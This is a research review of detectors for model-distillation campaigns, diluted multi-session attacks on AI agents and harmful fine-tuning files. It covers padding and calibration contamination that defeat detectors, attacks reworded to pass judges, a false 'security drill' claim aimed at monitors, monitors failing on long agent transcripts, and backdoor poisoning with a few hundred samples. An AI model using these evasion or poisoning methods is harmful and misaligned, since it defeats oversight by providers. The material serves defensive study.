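A detector can try to find a distillation campaign made up of ordinary questions by comparing a whole window of traffic with past traffic, or by looking for accounts that behave alike. Two studies from 2026 tested such detectors and reached very different conclusions about false alarms.

### Comparing a window with past traffic

The detector from Liu and colleagues first turns each query into an embedding, which is similar for queries with similar meanings. It then measures how far the incoming window is from benign traffic with a statistic called *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

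MMD² = mean of k(x, x′) + mean of k(y, y′) − 2 × mean of k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are two different queries from the incoming window, y and y′ are two different queries from a benign window, and k measures similarity, from 1 for identical embeddings to 0 for very distant ones. If both windows come from the same kind of traffic, queries are as similar between windows as within them, and the terms cancel on average. If the average similarity is 0.30 within each window and 0.28 between them, MMD² is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.04.

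Padding a window with benign queries shrinks its MMD² quickly. If a fraction ρ of the queries comes from the attacker, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window of only attack queries, so a 5% share leaves 1/400 of the signal. The random error in MMD² falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of queries, so detecting half the share takes about four times as many queries. The number of attack queries that can hide in a window therefore grows as the square root of the window's size, as in the square-root law. On five of their test cases at a 5% share, Liu and colleagues found a recall of 1.2% with windows of 100 queries and 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

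They set the threshold without any examples of attacks, using the 95th percentile of MMD² across 1,000 pairs of benign windows. This threshold should flag about 5% of benign windows, but it flagged only 0.3%, apparently because they scored each incoming window by its average MMD² against 20 benign windows, and averages vary less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. When they also scored incoming windows with a single comparison, the false-positive rate per window was 5.3%.

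The main test used windows of 1,500 queries and 14 pairs of attack and benign sources, such as text derived from Wikipedia hidden among film reviews. Recall per window was 59.0% when attack queries made up 5% of the window, 93.7% at 10% and 100% at 25% or more.

Recall varied widely across the pairs in these averages. At a 5% share, it was 100% for two pairs and 4% for two others, in which the attacker's Wikipedia-derived queries were hidden among reading-comprehension questions. At 10%, recall was 51% and 61% for those two pairs and at least 99% for the other twelve. An attacker whose queries resemble the service's normal traffic would therefore be much harder to detect than the averages suggest.

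Liu and colleagues also adapted six older detectors to the same task. One of them, which averages each query's distance from the centre of benign traffic, had a recall of 70.5% at a 5% share, higher than MMD's. But it wrongly flagged 14.2% of benign windows, and the other five flagged between 7% and 17%. Because these rates differ so much, the results don't show which detector would catch the most attacks if all had the same false-positive rate.

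### False alarms on real weekly traffic

Liu and colleagues split each benign dataset at random, using one part for calibration and the other to measure false positives, so both parts had the same mix of topics. But a provider has to calibrate on past weeks and then judge a new one, in which people may ask about other things. One person also tends to ask several similar questions, so 1,500 real queries contain less independent information than 1,500 random draws.

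Khilar tested detectors on WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, treating each anonymised internet address as an account. In each test, 50 campaign accounts replaced 50 real ones and made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in a window. Together the campaign accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week, and each sent about as many as a typical real account, so volume alone would not reveal them.

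Khilar ran a version of the MMD test with a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign windows. The test flagged 11.6% of them and caught 60% of campaigns that asked questions from MetaMathQA, a public dataset of generated mathematics problems. Khilar used a different encoder, a simpler similarity measure and different window sizes, and took the threshold from the eight preceding weeks, so this wasn't an exact replication. Still, most of the other detectors also exceeded the 1% target on the same traffic. A test that scored accounts one at a time flagged 5.3% of benign windows, and Higher Criticism flagged 7.5%.

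False alarm rates depended heavily on the calibration data. Thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, flagged 12% of later benign weeks instead of 1%. Shuffling queries or accounts to create artificial benign weeks also failed, because it broke up the groups of similar users that cause false alarms. In a simulation with strongly clustered benign users, thresholds from shuffled data produced false alarms in 31% of windows for one test and 100% for another. Thresholds from whole past windows kept the rate at 0.6%.

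### Finding accounts that move together

Khilar's own detectors look for a group of accounts whose queries deviate from normal traffic in the same way. They start with a fingerprint for each account. For a randomly chosen frequency ω, each query contributes an arrow of length 1 whose angle depends on the query's embedding, and the detector adds up the account's arrows:

ρₐ(ω) = exp(−iω·φ(x₁)) + … + exp(−iω·φ(xₙ)),

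where φ(x) is the embedding of query x. If an account keeps returning to one topic, many of its arrows point the same way and the sum is long. If its topics vary, the arrows mostly cancel. The detector repeats this for 300 frequencies, subtracts what the same number of ordinary queries from the previous four weeks would have produced, and rescales the result so that popular topics don't look unusual. This gives each account a list of numbers, yₐ, that describes how its queries deviate from normal traffic.

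The *cross-account matrix* contains the product of every pair of these lists:

C_ab = yₐ·y_b / r,

where r is the length of the lists. Two accounts that deviate in the same direction have a large positive entry. The matrix's top eigenvector gives each account a weight, with the largest weights on the accounts that contribute most to the strongest shared pattern. The detector selects the smallest set of accounts that carries half of the total weight.

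It then gives this group a *two-scale score*, which is high when the group's queries concentrate on a broad topic without being near-copies of one another. Ordinary groups often send near-copies, for example because several people use the same template. The score is a ratio of two measurements of the same group, so changes that affect both largely cancel out. On the weeks Khilar used for development, this was the only detector that met the 1% target across whole weekly populations. It raised false alarms in 0.7% of benign windows.

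### Removing each account's own term

Padding defeats this method because the matrix also compares each account with itself. These diagonal entries are largest for accounts whose users have strong interests of their own, such as a student who asks only about chemistry.

Suppose the student's list has length 10, so that the diagonal entry contributes 10² = 100 (leaving out the division by r), and 50 campaign accounts each deviate by 2 in the same direction. Together the campaign accounts contribute 50 × 2² = 200, so the top eigenvector points to them. If the campaign accounts replace half their queries with ordinary ones, each deviation falls to 1 and their total to 50, so the top eigenvector points to the student instead.

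Khilar's remedy, called *hollowing*, first subtracts the average deviation of all accounts that week. It then sets the diagonal to zero and divides each remaining entry by the lengths of the two accounts' deviation vectors. Each entry becomes the cosine of the angle between the two deviations, which depends on their direction and not on their size. The student no longer contributes anything alone. The 50 campaign accounts still deviate in the same direction, so in this simplified example their total is 49 with or without padding. Real accounts also vary at random, and padding makes that variation larger relative to the shared signal, so hollowing only partly protects against padding.

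Khilar developed hollowing after seeing results on 24 test weeks, so results on those weeks could overstate how well the method works. The final test therefore used 17 later weeks that had not influenced the design, with all settings fixed in advance. It compared three detectors based on eigenvectors. *Two-scale* uses the original matrix, *hollowed* uses the corrected one, and *multi-outlier* scores up to 20 groups from the corrected matrix and keeps the highest score.

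| Windows flagged | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign traffic | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign of MetaMathQA questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, half padding | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' questions, with extra mathematics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Benign test run from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Benign test run from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The hollowed detector caught between 50% and 57% of padded campaigns, depending on the random draw. It caught 89% with a different encoder and 96% when the windows covered all accounts with at least five queries in the week. The other two detectors caught none in any of these settings. Multi-outlier uses the corrected matrix but still failed because a maximum over up to 20 scores needs a higher threshold.

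The false-positive rates are roughly twice the 1% target, but 17 weeks are too few to measure them precisely. The false alarms occurred in only two or three of those weeks, so a provider could go months without one and then get several at once. Benign users also behaved more alike than in the earlier test weeks. The hollowed matrix's top eigenvalue was 2.22 times as large as in shuffled traffic, compared with 1.14 times in the earlier weeks.

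The last two rows of the table show a serious problem for enforcement. In these tests, ordinary customers evaluated the model on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, and the two-scale detector flagged them as often as it flagged distillers. The detector picks out groups that concentrate on a topic most users rarely ask about, whatever their purpose. Khilar had designed its score to recognise generated datasets, but on the earlier weeks it caught 94% of campaigns of human-written GSM8K questions and 79% of generated ones. It caught only 1% of campaigns that used Alpaca, a generated dataset covering many topics.

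### An older answer to camouflage

Researchers studying fake reviews had faced the same kind of padding, which they call camouflage, a decade earlier. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, score a group of accounts and products by how densely the two are linked:

g(S) = (total weight of the links within S) / (number of accounts and products in S).

A link to a product with d reviews has weight 1/log(d + 5), so links to very popular products count for less.

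Suppose 100 fake accounts all review the same 20 products. If every link had weight 1, the group would have 2,000 links and 120 members, so its score would be 2,000/120, or about 16.7. Each account then adds 980 reviews of popular products. Only 2% of its reviews are now fake, but the group's score is still 16.7 because the new links lead outside the group. The weights of the original links don't change, since they depend on how many reviews the 20 products receive. If the weights depended on how many reviews each account writes, the extra reviews would lower the score.

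Searching every possible group would take too long, so Fraudar starts with all accounts and products, repeatedly removes the one that contributes least, and keeps the highest-scoring set it finds. Hooi and colleagues prove that this set scores at least half as high as the best possible one, which limits how much fraud can escape detection. In a dataset of TripAdvisor reviews, for example, 50 fake accounts reviewing between 100 and 1,000 products could stay hidden only if they made fewer than 2% of the possible links. The limit depends on the densest groups of honest users, since a sparser fraudulent group doesn't stand out.

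The Fraudar paper injected 200 fake accounts and 200 products into a sample of Amazon reviews. Fraudar's F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.95 when at least 4% of the possible links between the fraudulent accounts and products were present. This held when the fake accounts doubled their number of reviews by reviewing legitimate products as camouflage, and when the fraud came from hijacked accounts with real histories.

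On a 2009 Twitter graph with 1.47 billion follows, Fraudar found 4,031 accounts that on average followed 68% of a group of 4,313 accounts. Human labellers who didn't know which accounts Fraudar had picked judged 57% of a sample of these followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 12% of randomly chosen accounts.

Khilar applied Fraudar to chat traffic by sorting queries into 100 topics and treating the topics as products. Fraudar caught at most 1% of campaigns and raised false alarms in 2.9% of benign windows. Under Fraudar's guarantee, padding can't lower a group's score, but that doesn't help if the score was never unusual. The campaign didn't form an unusually dense group, presumably because a topic such as mathematics always has many honest users, whereas a product with fake reviews may have few honest ones.

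### Large populations

Fifty accounts would be 0.05% of a service with 100,000 users, far below the shares in the main WildChat tests. Khilar therefore kept the campaign the same and enlarged the population by pooling accounts from different weeks. No detector was both sensitive and well calibrated when the campaign made up 2.5% of the accounts or less. As the campaign's share fell from 20% to 0.5%, the two-scale detector's recall dropped from 100% to zero, even with a threshold chosen using the test data.

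The campaign's 50 accounts still scored above the threshold at every population size when Khilar supplied the correct list. The detector had stopped finding them on its own because other groups of similar users now dominated the top eigenvector. Multi-outlier uses eigenvectors beyond the top one, and with thresholds chosen from the test data it found at least 93% of unpadded campaigns among up to 10,000 accounts. With thresholds a provider could set in advance, its lowest false-positive rate was 5%, and at that rate it caught only 3% to 10% of padded campaigns.

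Dividing the population into small windows doesn't help either. When each window contained only one campaign account, every detector failed in all 352 tests because it had no second account to compare with the first.

The hollowed matrix is more useful when the provider already knows some of the campaign's accounts, for instance from a shared payment card. Starting with 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar added those with the most similar deviations and found 96% to 100% of the campaign. This test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

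A later study, Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, expands such a list using only the times at which requests start and finish. Padding the queries with ordinary text doesn't hide this signal. Suppose eight copies of a program take turns using 40 accounts. Individual accounts switch between busy and idle, but the total number of busy accounts hardly changes, because a copy that leaves one account soon starts on another. The study measures this with

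R = (variance of the total number of active requests) / (sum of the accounts' separate variances).

Unrelated accounts have an R of about 1. If each of the eight copies is busy 80% of the time and picks accounts at random, R is about 0.2.

Khilar added simulated groups of accounts to three hours of real traffic from Chutes, a public service for running AI models, which had 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts per hour. Given a fifth of a group's accounts and 20 minutes of data, the method ranked the rest of the group against other accounts with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 for four types of group. In a smaller test with 703 accounts, the AUC for one group was 0.97, but when Khilar took as many accounts from the top of the list as the group had, only 72% of them belonged to it.

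One of the four types was a legitimate company that spread its own work over ten accounts, which produces the same timing pattern as a campaign. The method also needs some known accounts to start from. Without them, a search for injected groups failed in all three hours. An attacker who knew about the method could weaken it considerably.

### Contaminated calibration data

All these detectors learn what is normal from past traffic, which may already contain an undetected campaign. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack queries to the benign reference data and then recalculating the threshold:

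| Attack queries in the reference data | Benign windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The pattern follows from the formula for MMD. If attack queries make up a fraction c of the reference data and a fraction ρ of the window, the expected MMD² is proportional to (ρ − c)². When 5% of the reference data are attack queries, a window with 5% attack queries looks normal. Benign windows and windows with 10% attack queries are equally far from the reference data, so the detector flags them at similar rates.

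A provider would notice if its detector suddenly flagged 63% of benign windows, but the contamination in Khilar's test is harder to notice because it makes the detectors flag fewer windows. The campaign grew gradually over the eight weeks before the test, so its scores entered the record of supposedly benign weeks and raised the threshold. On the 17 later weeks, recall for unpadded campaigns fell from 98% to 32% for the hollowed detector, from 80% to 2% for the two-scale detector and from 89% to zero for the multi-outlier detector.

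A longer history does little to protect the threshold from contamination. A threshold meant to flag 1% of benign windows depends on the highest 1% of past scores, and a single contaminated week makes up 3% of a 31-week history. On the earlier test weeks, where gradual growth had cut two-scale recall from 95% to 12%, comparing traffic with an old, frozen reference raised recall to 44% but increased the false-positive rate to 5.2%. Old data are less exposed to recent contamination but become outdated as users' interests change. Khilar advises keeping frozen references alongside the rolling ones and checking how far their thresholds drift apart, but had no detector that solved the problem. A detector based on a growing gap between the two references caught only 3% of gradual campaigns.

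### What padding costs the attacker

An attacker who asks less useful questions to evade detection may learn less from the answers. Liu and colleagues measured this for an attack that copies a model for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. When the attacker chose queries that looked more like benign traffic, the detector's recall on windows with a 5% attack share fell from 84% to 70%, and the copy's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the copy lost about a third of its advantage over chance. The detector still caught every window in which the attack made up 10% or more of the traffic.

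Khilar trained small language models on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected, then tested them on 400 GSM8K problems. SmolLM2-360M, a very small model that could solve only 3.5% of the problems at first, improved as follows:

| Queries | Gain without padding | Gain with half padding | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 points | 3.9 points | 48% |
| 3,000 | 10.4 points | 7.6 points | 27% |
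| 10,000 | 15.9 points | 12.1 points | 24% |

The padding did not improve the model's mathematics, so a padded campaign achieved about as much as an unpadded one half its size. An attacker could compensate by sending twice as many queries, but this would double the cost and give the provider more traffic to detect.

Hiding from all the detectors reduced the gains more. A campaign of real users' questions, half of them about mathematics, gained 2.2 points from 3,000 queries, compared with 10.4 for the MetaMathQA campaign. The most successful hidden campaign gained 4.4 points, 42% of the MetaMathQA campaign's gain. It used a language model to rewrite mathematics problems in the style of WildChat users, but a classifier accepted only 7.9% of the rewrites as user-like. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably imitate users better.

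Making half the queries padding had no measurable effect on the student model's gains when it already had most of the skill. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions and no more from 900, probably because it only needed to learn the answer format. A distiller who starts with a capable model may therefore be able to hide queries among padding without reducing the gains from training, at least for skills the model already has.

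Detection can also come too late to prevent the loss. On the 17 later weeks, the hollowed detector typically flagged a half-padded campaign in its first week, but by then the student would have gained an estimated 5.6 points. The two-scale detector typically raised no alarm within 16 weeks. These results assume that the provider acts on every weekly alarm, but a quarter of the simulated 16-week periods with no campaign also produced an alarm.

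The estimates of how much hiding hinders a campaign rest on one very small student model, one benchmark and two training runs per campaign. The answers came from existing datasets and chat logs, so no campaign queried a live model. The hidden campaigns gained 1.1 to 4.4 points, or about 4 to 18 more problems solved out of 400.

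## Experiments with language models that read whole histories

Some language models can now process a million tokens or more at once. A provider could give one an account's whole history and ask whether it contains an attack. The model would read the messages themselves, so it could detect connections that no aggregation rule can recover from item scores.

### Three designs on the same histories

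Azarafrooz compared three designs of this kind on CSTM-Bench, a collection of artificial conversations with AI agents. Each of its two splits has 54 histories, of which 26 contain an attack, 14 contain plainly benign work, and 14 contain benign work that looks like an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by a request for one more. An attack history has 22 to 40 messages, each in its own session, and about four of them belong to the attack. In these four or so messages, the attack typically makes up 2% to 20% of the text.

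The second split contains the same histories, but the attacks look more innocent. A judge had flagged 113 sessions in the attack histories, and a stronger model reworded each one, trying up to six times to get it past that judge. The model had to keep the details that link the sessions, such as file names and web addresses. It succeeded with 90 of the 113.

All three designs use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

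- The session judge reads each session separately and flags the history if it flags any session.
- The full-log review reads every message in order in a single call.
- The buffer keeps up to 50 messages that look most unusual for the agent's job, and the model reads only those.

| | Session judge | Full-log review | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacks flagged | 26 of 26 | 23 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
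| Rewritten attacks flagged | 14 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 19 of 26 |
| Plainly benign histories flagged | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Confusingly benign histories flagged | 9 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Precision, original attacks | 68% | 77% | 89% |
| Precision, rewritten attacks | 54% | 65% | 86% |

Precision here is the share of flagged histories that contained an attack, whereas Azarafrooz defines it as 1 minus the false-positive rate per benign history. It looks high because almost half of the histories contain attacks. If only one history in 1,000 did, and half of the benign ones were as confusing as these, fewer than 1% of the buffer's alarms would be real. The zeros for the 14 plainly benign histories are also weak evidence, since a design that wrongly flagged 19% of such histories would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 14.

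### Dilution or truncation

Azarafrooz blames dilution for the attacks that the full-log review missed. The longest history had about 133,000 tokens and the model can read 1,000,000, so nothing was cut off. The full-log review missed three of the original attacks, and the session judge flagged all three. In six of the rewritten histories, the judge still flagged at least one session, but the same model flagged nothing when it read the whole history.

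This rules out truncation as the cause but doesn't prove that dilution is responsible. The session judge wrongly flagged 12 of the 28 benign histories, while the full-log review wrongly flagged 7, so the judge may catch more attacks partly because it flags more histories overall. The two designs also used different instructions. CSTM-Bench keeps the ratio of benign to attack traffic fixed, so it can't show whether recall falls as an attacker adds padding.

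The buffer's results fit the dilution explanation better. Among the 14 rewritten attacks that the session judge still caught, the buffer caught 13 and the full-log review caught 8. Among the 12 that no longer had a suspicious session, the buffer caught 6 and the full-log review caught 5. Selecting messages therefore seems to help when a suspicious message is lost among benign ones, but hardly at all when the messages are harmful only in combination. Overall recall doesn't show this difference because the attacks mix dilution with decomposition.

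These are small numbers. The buffer and the full-log review gave different verdicts on eight of the rewritten attacks, and the buffer's verdict was correct for seven of them. If the two designs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz advises readers to treat every figure as directional rather than precise.

The study also tested only one family of models, with first-draft prompts. The rewriting model tried to fool only the session judge, so the buffer has not yet been tested against an attacker trying to get past it. Azarafrooz works at Intrinsec AI, a security company that has published a plugin similar to the buffer.

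Full-log review is also vulnerable because the reviewing model reads text that the attacker wrote. Some attacks in CSTM-Bench end with a session in which the attacker claims that the earlier sessions were an authorised security drill. The model can't check this claim, so the benchmark counts a withdrawn alarm as a miss.

### What the buffer discards

To set up the buffer, a language model writes example sentences that comply with the agent's written policy. The embeddings of these sentences have an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary around it. A new message with embedding x gets the weight

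w(x) = max(0, ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) − τ),

where the threshold τ is based on the 90th percentile of the compliant examples. The weight is high when a message is far from what the policy would lead one to expect. The buffer discards messages with zero weight and presents the rest in order of weight. If more than 50 remain, it merges similar messages and shows the model only the text of the one with the highest weight.

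This is a form of top-k selection in which a language model reads the selected items instead of averaging their scores. It has the same weakness, since the model can't find a harmful message that the ranking has removed. The buffer missed one rewritten attack, in which the user switched identities between sessions, that the full-log review caught. Azarafrooz attributes the miss to softer wording that lowered the important messages in the ranking.

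The buffer had room for every message, since no attack history had more than 40 messages. Its advantage over the full-log review must therefore come from the messages it rejected outright, the order in which it presented the others, or the separate instructions the model received with the buffer. Azarafrooz lists the effect of those instructions as an open question.

Longer histories would be a harder test. If benign messages scored like the compliant examples, about 100 in every 1,000 would pass the threshold, and there are only 50 places. An attacker could make this worse by padding the history with harmless messages on unusual subjects.

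### Safety classifiers on long inputs

Experiments that vary the amount of padding give more direct evidence of dilution. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages in neutral text from Wikipedia and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 13 open safety classifiers, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and ran two of them at two levels of strictness. Average recall across the 13, using the stricter level for those two, fell from 76% to 25%. The size of the drop varied widely. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's fell only from 84% to 69%.

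To separate the effects of dilution and length, Chen and colleagues also tested inputs of the same length made up of copies of the harmful passage. Average recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Length alone therefore causes some of the loss, and dilution apparently causes most of the rest. The comparison may overstate the effect of dilution, because repeating the passage gives a classifier more chances to detect the harm.

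Some of the lost recall may be due to poor calibration. Between the shortest and longest inputs, Qwen3Guard-Gen's recall at its stricter setting fell from 88% to 33%, but the share of benign inputs it wrongly flagged also fell, from 15% to 5%. A lower threshold for long inputs might recover some of the recall, as recalibration did for the probe that Bosco and Srinivasan tested.

Chen and colleagues had more success splitting the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagging the whole input if the classifier flagged any chunk. They chose the chunk size for each input length and left inputs whole where splitting didn't help. Across six classifiers, the F-measure rose from 40% to 79% on the longest inputs.

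This is the maximum rule again, with the same problem of false alarms. If errors were independent, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate per chunk would flag 72% of the longest benign inputs, which contain 128 chunks of 256 words. The main experiment probably understates the problem, because the researchers had removed any filler passage that at least one of a group of classifiers flagged. With filler from chats, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia, the method still raised the F-measure by 12 to 24 points.

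Larger models also have trouble with long inputs. Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), tested frontier models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as monitors of coding agents, whose transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens. The models missed dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. Even obvious attacks were much harder to detect in the middle of a long transcript, and none of the three monitors tested on these attacks caught them all. More reasoning usually raised recall.

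*The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports a test of seven monitors on transcripts that grew from 2 to 64 turns. The monitors had the information they needed to detect a violation. Their average performance declined smoothly as the transcripts grew, but no single monitor followed that pattern. Two that were nearly perfect on short transcripts did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-transcript results predicted the drop. A provider would therefore have to test its own monitor on transcripts as long as those it expects to see.

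Removing the padding isn't enough if the classifier can't recognize how the steps of an attack fit together. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested safety classifiers on harmful tasks split into steps, with no benign filler. No classifier flagged more than 5% of the first steps, and the best flagged only 27% of the tasks when given all the steps at once.

### Summarising before reviewing

A provider can also shorten a history by summarising every interaction, so that even ordinary-looking ones leave some trace. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses this approach to monitor a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer.

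The system first uses a language model to summarise each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the languages used. A model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern that describes the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. The model also assigns a level of harm, which determines whether a person reviews the case.

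The second stage is meant to find harm that no single interaction reveals. A request to click a button on a website might be part of a software test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each click separately can't distinguish the two, but a summary of hundreds of interactions might show the difference. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, a harm its instructions did not explicitly cover.

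Sumers and colleagues had people compare summaries of single interactions with the originals. The reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether the interaction was harmful. These figures come from a varied sample of computer use, so they don't show how often a summary omits a single harmful step buried in a long interaction. A model that summarises 200,000 tokens in 300 has to recognise the harmful step as important to include it. The model may also omit an address or file name that looks trivial in one session but would link that session to another.

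The reports on whole accounts are harder to check. Reviewers read each report first. If they agreed that it looked concerning, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This procedure finds false alarms but misses harmful accounts whose reports look harmless. Sumers and colleagues say the reports were highly reliable in practice, but they give no recall or false-positive rate for accounts.

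*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) provides some outside support. In its tests, hierarchical summarisation made language models better at detecting harmful computer use, and stronger models benefited more. The paper explains that low-level actions often lack context. Copying an image, for example, may be part of a routine backup or a covert theft.

### When a monitor first notices harm

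A monitor that reads a history as it happens can also flag a harmful one too early or too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* measures this with about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work. Each harmful transcript has a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, the agent sets out to send a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. The benchmark gives credit only if the monitor's first flag falls between those two messages.

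The researchers tested several monitors on decomposed attacks, allowing each to flag at most 10% of benign transcripts. With the model Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the results were:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, alone | 78% | 33% |
| The history so far, for harmful intent | 96% | 17% |
| The history so far, for harm in the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
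| Quotations that a first model call picks from the history | 93% | 50% |

Reading the history raised recall, but most of the badly timed flags came before the window. The figures in the last column are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the test data. Fixing the threshold in advance lowered the share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

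Many early flags are reasonable. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, which the benchmark doesn't yet count as harm. Only one had no basis. The monitor that looked for harmful intent often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, which the benchmark doesn't credit. When the researchers used only its scores for the agent's messages, its share of well-timed flags rose from 17% to 41%. An early flag may be useful to a provider that selects accounts for human review, but it is a problem if it interrupts an agent's legitimate work.

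The monitors also flagged many transcripts in which the agent did nothing harmful. In one test, the agent refused at the first harmful step, but the monitor that judged intent still flagged 95% of the transcripts, and the one that judged the agent's actions flagged 47%. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives, although a provider looking for malicious users might want to see many of these cases.

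The researchers also tested mild dilution by inserting an unrelated benign request, with a probability of one half, between each pair of consecutive steps in an attack. Recall fell by only 1 to 5 percentage points. A typical attack had seven steps, so this added about three benign requests. Attack histories in CSTM-Bench are much more diluted, with about five benign messages for every harmful one.

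## Tests of screening for fine-tuning datasets

Some companies that sell access to language models also let customers fine-tune them. A customer uploads a file of example requests and answers, often thousands, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on it. A malicious customer can use this to make the copy answer requests the original would refuse. The provider can screen the file before training and test the copy before releasing it.

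Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft scores the data for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and withholds the model if harmful answers exceed an "acceptable rate". The document doesn't state either threshold, or whether a single bad example is enough to stop a job.

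OpenAI tests each trained model in 13 categories and blocks it if too many test answers in any category fail, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. It also screens training files. It rejected one customer's file because the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or tries to produce outputs that do, according to the message quoted in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*. "Too many" could mean a number or a percentage. This customer and another, in *Fine-tuning blocked*, say OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged none of their examples, so the file check probably uses something else as well.

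OpenAI is closing this service, and its remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027 (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). But in February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of two older OpenAI models for its current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*).

If a provider limits the percentage of harmful examples in a file, a customer can get around the limit by adding benign ones. Suppose the provider rejects any file in which it flags more than 1% of the examples. A file of 5,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, is 2% harmful and fails. Adding 10,000 benign examples lowers the share to 0.67%, and the file passes with all 100 harmful examples still in it. The rule would still be reasonable if the extra examples made the harmful ones less effective.

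### Does the number or the share matter?

Early work showed that very few harmful examples can be enough to weaken a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that training on 10 openly harmful examples, for less than $0.20, removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. Training on 10 to 100 other examples that moderation tools didn't flag had a similar effect. But in the first experiment the harmful examples were the whole training set, so we can't tell whether the effect depended on their number or their share of the data.

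In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models received proportionally more clean text, but the number of poisoned documents was always 100, 250 or 500, so a given number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of the larger models' training data. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that is easy to measure during training.

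The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so diluting them more than twentyfold made almost no difference.

A second experiment more closely resembles the problem a provider faces. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

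The figure of 250 comes from one simple behaviour in models of at most 13 billion parameters, so it is not a general safety limit. More complex behaviours may need more examples. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during initial training didn't survive later fine-tuning, and further training on clean text gradually weakened them.

For some kinds of poisoning, the share of poisoned examples matters. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) shifted a model's general preferences, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. One possible explanation is that a change in general behaviour has to compete with every clean example in the file, whereas clean examples don't interfere with a response tied to a trigger phrase because they don't contain the phrase.

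A provider doesn't know which kind of attack it faces, so it can't assume that a low harmful share is safe.

### Capping the number of flagged examples

The provider can score every example and reject the file if the number of flagged examples exceeds a cap. As with flagged photographs, the cap has to depend on the size of the file. OpenAI accepts files with as few as 10 examples, so a fixed cap of 18 would let through a file of 10 harmful examples.

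Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful examples and 0.1% of benign ones, and the provider accepts false alarms on at most 1% of clean files. If errors are independent, the results are:

| Benign examples in the file | Cap on flags | Chance of catching 10 harmful examples | Chance of catching 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 18 | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 124 | 6% | over 99.9% |

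A cap would therefore work well against an attack that needs hundreds of recognisable examples, however much benign data surrounds them, but it wouldn't stop one that needs only ten in a large file.

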